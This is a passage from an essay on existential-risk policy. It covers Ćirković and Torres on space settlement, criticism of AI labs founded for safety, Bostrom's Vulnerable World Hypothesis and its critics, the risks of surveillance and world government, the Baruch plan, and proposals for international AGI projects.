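Ćirković's most general objection is that people may become just as diverse if they stay on Earth. If they redesign their minds and bodies here, groups that mistrust each other will live side by side, where attacking is much easier. Preventing this would take an oppressive government that suppressed diversity everywhere, and he thinks uniformity imposed by force has caused far more suffering than diversity has. Torres could reply that delaying space settlement is a much smaller restriction than controlling how people live on Earth, and that we can support the delay without supporting such control.

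They also disagree about aliens. Torres assumes that no other species can settle the universe. Ćirković replies that if one can, a humanity that stayed on Earth would leave the resources of space to that species. He adds that Earth would be an easy target if Torres were right that spacefaring species always fight.

How much humanity would lose by delaying space settlement depends on which dangers settlement is meant to protect against. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found that the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which implies a risk of less than 0.6% over a five-century delay. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore little reason to hurry. Human-made dangers might be a stronger reason, but a young settlement that still depended on supplies from Earth would die out if Earth could no longer send them. Humanity would therefore lose little from Deudney's delay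 if the alternative were a few dependent outposts, but much more if people could build a self-sufficient settlement within a century and keep the peace with it.

### AI companies founded for safety

Critics have made a similar charge against companies founded to make AI safer. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what might happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, wrote that the launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by destroying an early spirit of cooperation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also warned of a competitive race and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, faces the same criticism. In *Core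 Views on AI Safety* (2023), it answered that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that it had held back its model Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up progress. This is a good answer if other companies would have built equally capable systems just as soon. Otherwise, the safety research must reduce the risk by more than the extra competition increases it, and nobody can observe how the race would have gone without these companies.

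## Concentrating power to prevent catastrophe

Governments could also try to prevent extinction by political means, such as watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack or giving one authority power over every country. Like asteroid defences, these measures can add risk as well as reduce it. The added risk is harder to estimate because it depends on who will hold the power, perhaps long after the people who granted it have died.

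### The urn of inventions

Bostrom sets out the best-known argument for such measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, since people cannot un-invent things.

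Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep the discovery secret without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded.

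The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

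He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks this would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. Someone whose main aim is survival should require a worse threat before accepting such measures, because humanity could recover from the loss of 1.2 billion people but not, by definition, from a permanent tyranny.

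| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause enormous harm | Weapons that let whichever country strikes first win safely |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight harm, which adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 °C of warming |
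| 0 | Careful people use a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Bostrom thinks that preventive policing and global governance would together protect the world against most of these. The policing would have to be good enough to intercept almost anybody who prepares an act of mass destruction, and the governance strong enough to make states cooperate whenever failing to do so would be devastating.

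### Why the policing would have to be nearly perfect

Milder measures would do little against the first type of vulnerability. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be.

Suppose that each attacker could kill anywhere from a million to ten billion people, with every tenfold step equally likely, and that there are just enough attackers to devastate civilisation if each kills a million. Halving the number of attackers has the same effect as halving the power of each weapon, which is a change of about 0.3 of a power of ten. Since the range covers four powers of ten, this prevents devastation in 0.3/4, or about 7.5%, of cases. By the same calculation, police who caught 90% of attackers before they struck would reduce the risk by a quarter, and catching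 99% would only halve it.

Bostrom describes a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", that might catch nearly all of them. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

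He also expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that would mean at least 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Policing individuals would not stop states from attacking each other, and Bostrom thinks it might make wars worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. An international authority would therefore have to forbid dangerous weapons everywhere, perhaps while keeping a nuclear arsenal of its own. If one person with a laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, the authority could not let any country refuse to monitor its citizens, even one whose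 constitution protected privacy. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could fill this role by imposing the rules on everyone else.

### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom doesn't say whether people should build such a system. He says little about the arguments against it because he thinks readers already know them, and he warns that his brevity doesn't mean the arguments are weak. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government would be a "single point of failure". If its rulers adopted a harmful ideology, they might never let anyone try an alternative.

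Waiting until a danger is obvious may not work either. A blogger might explain how to turn a published discovery into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts the risk that someone might switch the system on to impose totalitarian rule.

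To reduce that risk, he suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve each use of the system, and that officials should see only the information they need. He adds that a well-meant project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but the project might instead give a frightened government a finished system that would otherwise have taken it years to build.

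### How a world government could become permanent

In a passage from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that he quoted on the blog Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. He thought that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily help bring this one about.

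According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan attributes the end of earlier totalitarian regimes to military defeat and succession. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the men who followed Stalin and Mao relaxed the systems they inherited. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and could more easily choose loyal successors. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan explained that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the regime. A regime without rivals can keep its future leaders ignorant without this risk.

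The Effective Altruism Forum post *Stable totalitarianism* replies that a regime would have to take several unlikely steps to last, such as dominating a large part of the world and then entrenching itself. If there were three such steps, each with a one in five chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be one in 125. But a world government founded to prevent extinction would already have taken the first step, which would raise its chance to one in 25.

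The loss of value here is uncertain but severe, whereas in the Strong World Government case it was certain but modest. A world government might remove a 1% risk of extinction but have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys most of the future's value. Someone who counts only extinction should accept it, but someone who follows maxipok should refuse, because such a tyranny is an existential catastrophe too. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would, without safeguards, create very significant existential risks of its own.

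### How it could lead to extinction

A tyranny could also fail by the narrower standard of keeping people alive. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain that peasants needed to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the famine went on to kill tens of millions of people. China began importing grain from Canada and Australia in 1961, but a world government that made the same mistake everywhere would have no other country to buy from.

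Rulers can also hide the accidents that others most need to know about. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but if a more contagious disease escaped, the same secrecy could prevent the world from containing it.

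Whether one government is safer than many depends largely on whether a mistake in one country can destroy the others. The table uses invented figures to compare ten independent governments with a single one.

| Danger in a given century | Chance of worldwide disaster with ten governments | With one |
|---|---|---|
| A government has a 10% chance of ruining its own society | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
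| A government has a 1% chance of letting someone release a disease that kills everyone | 9.6% | 1% |

In the top row, the world is lost only if all ten governments fail, and in the bottom row it is lost if even one does. The figures assume that governments fail independently and that a world government is no more careless than the others, but it might well be. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people it harmed could not move somewhere better, so it would lose one of the pressures that now discourage bad policy.

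Centralising control of weapons also makes it easier for a small group to seize them. During the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear attack. If the world had only one nuclear arsenal, a coup would no longer risk a nuclear war between countries, but nobody could deter whoever seized the weapons.

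War could also break out before a world government existed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some would probably fight rather than submit to a foreign authority. Even a union formed peacefully could later split in a civil war, and each side might then have part of the nuclear arsenal.

### When precaution backfires

Preventing extinction requires people to act before they have seen the danger, since nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards. In 2013 Bostrom warned that few institutions can do this well and that imperfect attempts could easily increase existential risk overall. People might, he wrote, use speculative dangers to excuse self-serving aggression, oppressive security agencies, or limits on the liberties that keep societies "free and sane". As a possible remedy, he suggested that people who become more worried about extinction should worry less about smaller dangers,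 such as an occasional terrorist attack that kills a few thousand.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how this can happen with a less extreme danger. The United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards. The North Korean government, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, has cited Iraq's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

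### The years of the American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and people proposed both an international authority and a war to stop other countries from getting them. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a weapon, beginning with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

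The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its research while the Americans still had bombs, and to trust a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, as it was. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan stalled.

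The authority Baruch proposed would have been powerful, but only over one technology. To avoid a single point of failure, the American report on which he based his plan proposed spreading the plants around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, this would alert the other countries, which would have plants too. According to Bostrom, most scientists in the American bomb project favoured proposals of this kind, but by then they had little say in policy.

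In May 1948, Bertrand Russell was still prepared to force the Soviet Union into an international system. He predicted in a letter that month that if war came, the Red Army would occupy Western Europe, the United States would have to bomb it, and the region might be lost to civilisation for centuries. He thought the war would still be worth fighting because it would end communism and establish a world government.

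The United States had too few bombs for the quick victory Russell sometimes hoped for, and victory alone would not have preserved its nuclear monopoly. Scientists in many countries understood the physics, and Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have built its bomb within another year or two even without its spies. To keep the monopoly, the United States would have had to inspect every industrial country indefinitely. A preventive war would therefore have either briefly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons or created a world government by conquest, with the dangers of a state that nobody outside could correct.

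The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the atomic war Russell had expected did not happen. This counts heavily against anyone who was sure it would. Suppose a person in 1948 thought the chance of the Cold War leading to nuclear war was either 90% or 10%, and considered the two figures equally likely. After four decades without nuclear war, her confidence in the 90% figure should have fallen from 50% to 10%.

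It is much harder to tell whether the risk was moderate or small. If the higher figure had been a 50% chance of war, her confidence in it would have fallen only from 50% to about 36%. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers were more likely than not to have a nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability was always very low. So Russell may have been right that a world with two nuclear powers was extremely dangerous. The peace that followed shows only that survival was possible without preventive war.

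### The charge that survival excuses anything

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that this way of thinking about survival invites extreme measures. They cite the philosophers Peter Singer and Émile Torres, who warn that almost any action can seem justified if it is supposed to improve humanity's chance of surviving to spread beyond the Earth. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most people who hold such views of wanting to do terrible things, but they compare the danger to communism, which Stalin used as an excuse for dictatorship though Marx never intended it as one.

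Preventive war shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 100 million people and lowered the risk of extinction by one in 2,000. If extinction would have prevented 10^16 future lives, the war would have saved 5 × 10^12 lives in expectation, or 50,000 for each person killed. Russell did not argue this way, but someone who accepted these figures and maximised expected value would have to support the war.

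Cremer and Kemp find a similar willingness to use force in some of Bostrom's early work. Bostrom argued that if a country went ahead outside any international controls with a technology that could destroy all life, others should treat this as aggression and could be justified in attacking first. Cremer and Kemp also object to the Panopticon. They see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create the greatest dangers often control the surveillance too.

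Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might misuse them. Bostrom agrees that researchers should avoid some lines of work, such as easier ways to enrich uranium, but thinks that halting technology in general is unrealistic. Whether a ban can work without mass surveillance depends largely on how hard the technology is to build. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, so enforcing a ban on such plants doesn't require cameras in people's homes. If a weapon needed only glass, metal and a battery, a ban would do almost nothing without the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp oppose.

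A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government and would agree that they are enormous. That is fair to Bostrom, but Cremer and Kemp also worry about how rulers might use his argument. His paper advises anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. An aspiring dictator could quote that advice and leave out the paper's warnings.

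Another reply is that people have rights that nobody may violate, even to save humanity. But many philosophers think rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and 10^16 lives would then be enough to override almost any right. A right would still apply at those stakes only if it is absolute, or if future people's claims cannot be added together, as on Scanlon's view.

People who care only about survival also have a reason to respect such constraints. Suppose that on 100 occasions a leader says seizing power will prevent extinction. One claim is right, and that seizure removes a 10% risk, but the other 99 are wrong, and each of those seizures adds a 0.2% risk. Agreeing every time removes 10 percentage points of risk and adds nearly 20. If nobody can tell in advance which claim is true, refusing all of them is safer. A firm rule is less attractive when outsiders can check the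 claims, which is a strong reason to insist that leaders let them.

### Limits on emergency power

Emergency powers are meant to be temporary. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with crises and required them to step down within six months. This worked for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

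Modern legislatures have found it hard to let emergency powers lapse. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date forces legislators to debate a power, but it does not guarantee that they will give it up.

Cremer and Kemp call the tendency to respond to disaster by tightening control the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the size of the disaster. Governments that rely heavily on such powers may also be worse at rescuing people for other reasons, so the powers may not have caused the additional deaths. A clearer example is the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which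 the threat of sudden attack was supposed to justify. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate proposals for reducing extinction risk. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small elites, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill a large share of them. But voters may be less careful with the lives of others. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. Citizens' assemblies would therefore be a better check on global surveillance, which everyone would have to live under, than on an attack against a foreign country.

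### Bodies with narrower powers

States can cooperate against particular dangers without creating a world government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, an international organisation inspects its members' factories and monitors the destruction of their weapons. It has no army and no power to govern. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stocks that any member had declared. The system is imperfect, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while expanding a huge secret biological weapons programme.

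Bostrom doubts that cooperation of this kind would be enough against the worst dangers. The superpowers agreed for decades that nuclear war was a serious threat, and eliminating most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they made only limited cuts. He still recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work with them. These carry little risk of tyranny, and governments can repeal them if they fail.

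Some recent proposals would apply the same approach to AGI. In January 2026, Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, which examines whether governments should develop AGI together. MacAskill's note in the series, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively concludes that a joint project is feasible and desirable. He includes a draft treaty but expects many of its details to be wrong, and he describes the note as work in progress that he does not plan to pursue.

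In an interview for Forethought, the researcher Rose Hadshar discusses one model, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Following this model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the American partner 61% of the shares. A permanent agreement replaced this in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up control later, at least for satellites.

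Giving up control of AGI might be much harder. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what might happen after a company, a country or a coalition builds it. Competitors might soon catch up, and little would change. But if the first developer gained an overwhelming advantage, it could become a world government in practice, whatever the terms of its founding treaty. Countries outside the project might anticipate this and try to prevent it, as the Soviet Union refused to depend on an authority that it expected its rival to dominate.

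MacAskill also proposed a more temporary measure in *Idea* (2026), a post about an "intelligence explosion convention". Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had reached an agreed threshold, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and call an international convention to decide what to do next. A pause that short gives nobody lasting power, but it leaves little time to reach an agreement. The negotiators who discussed Baruch's plan in 1946 had six months and did not reach one.
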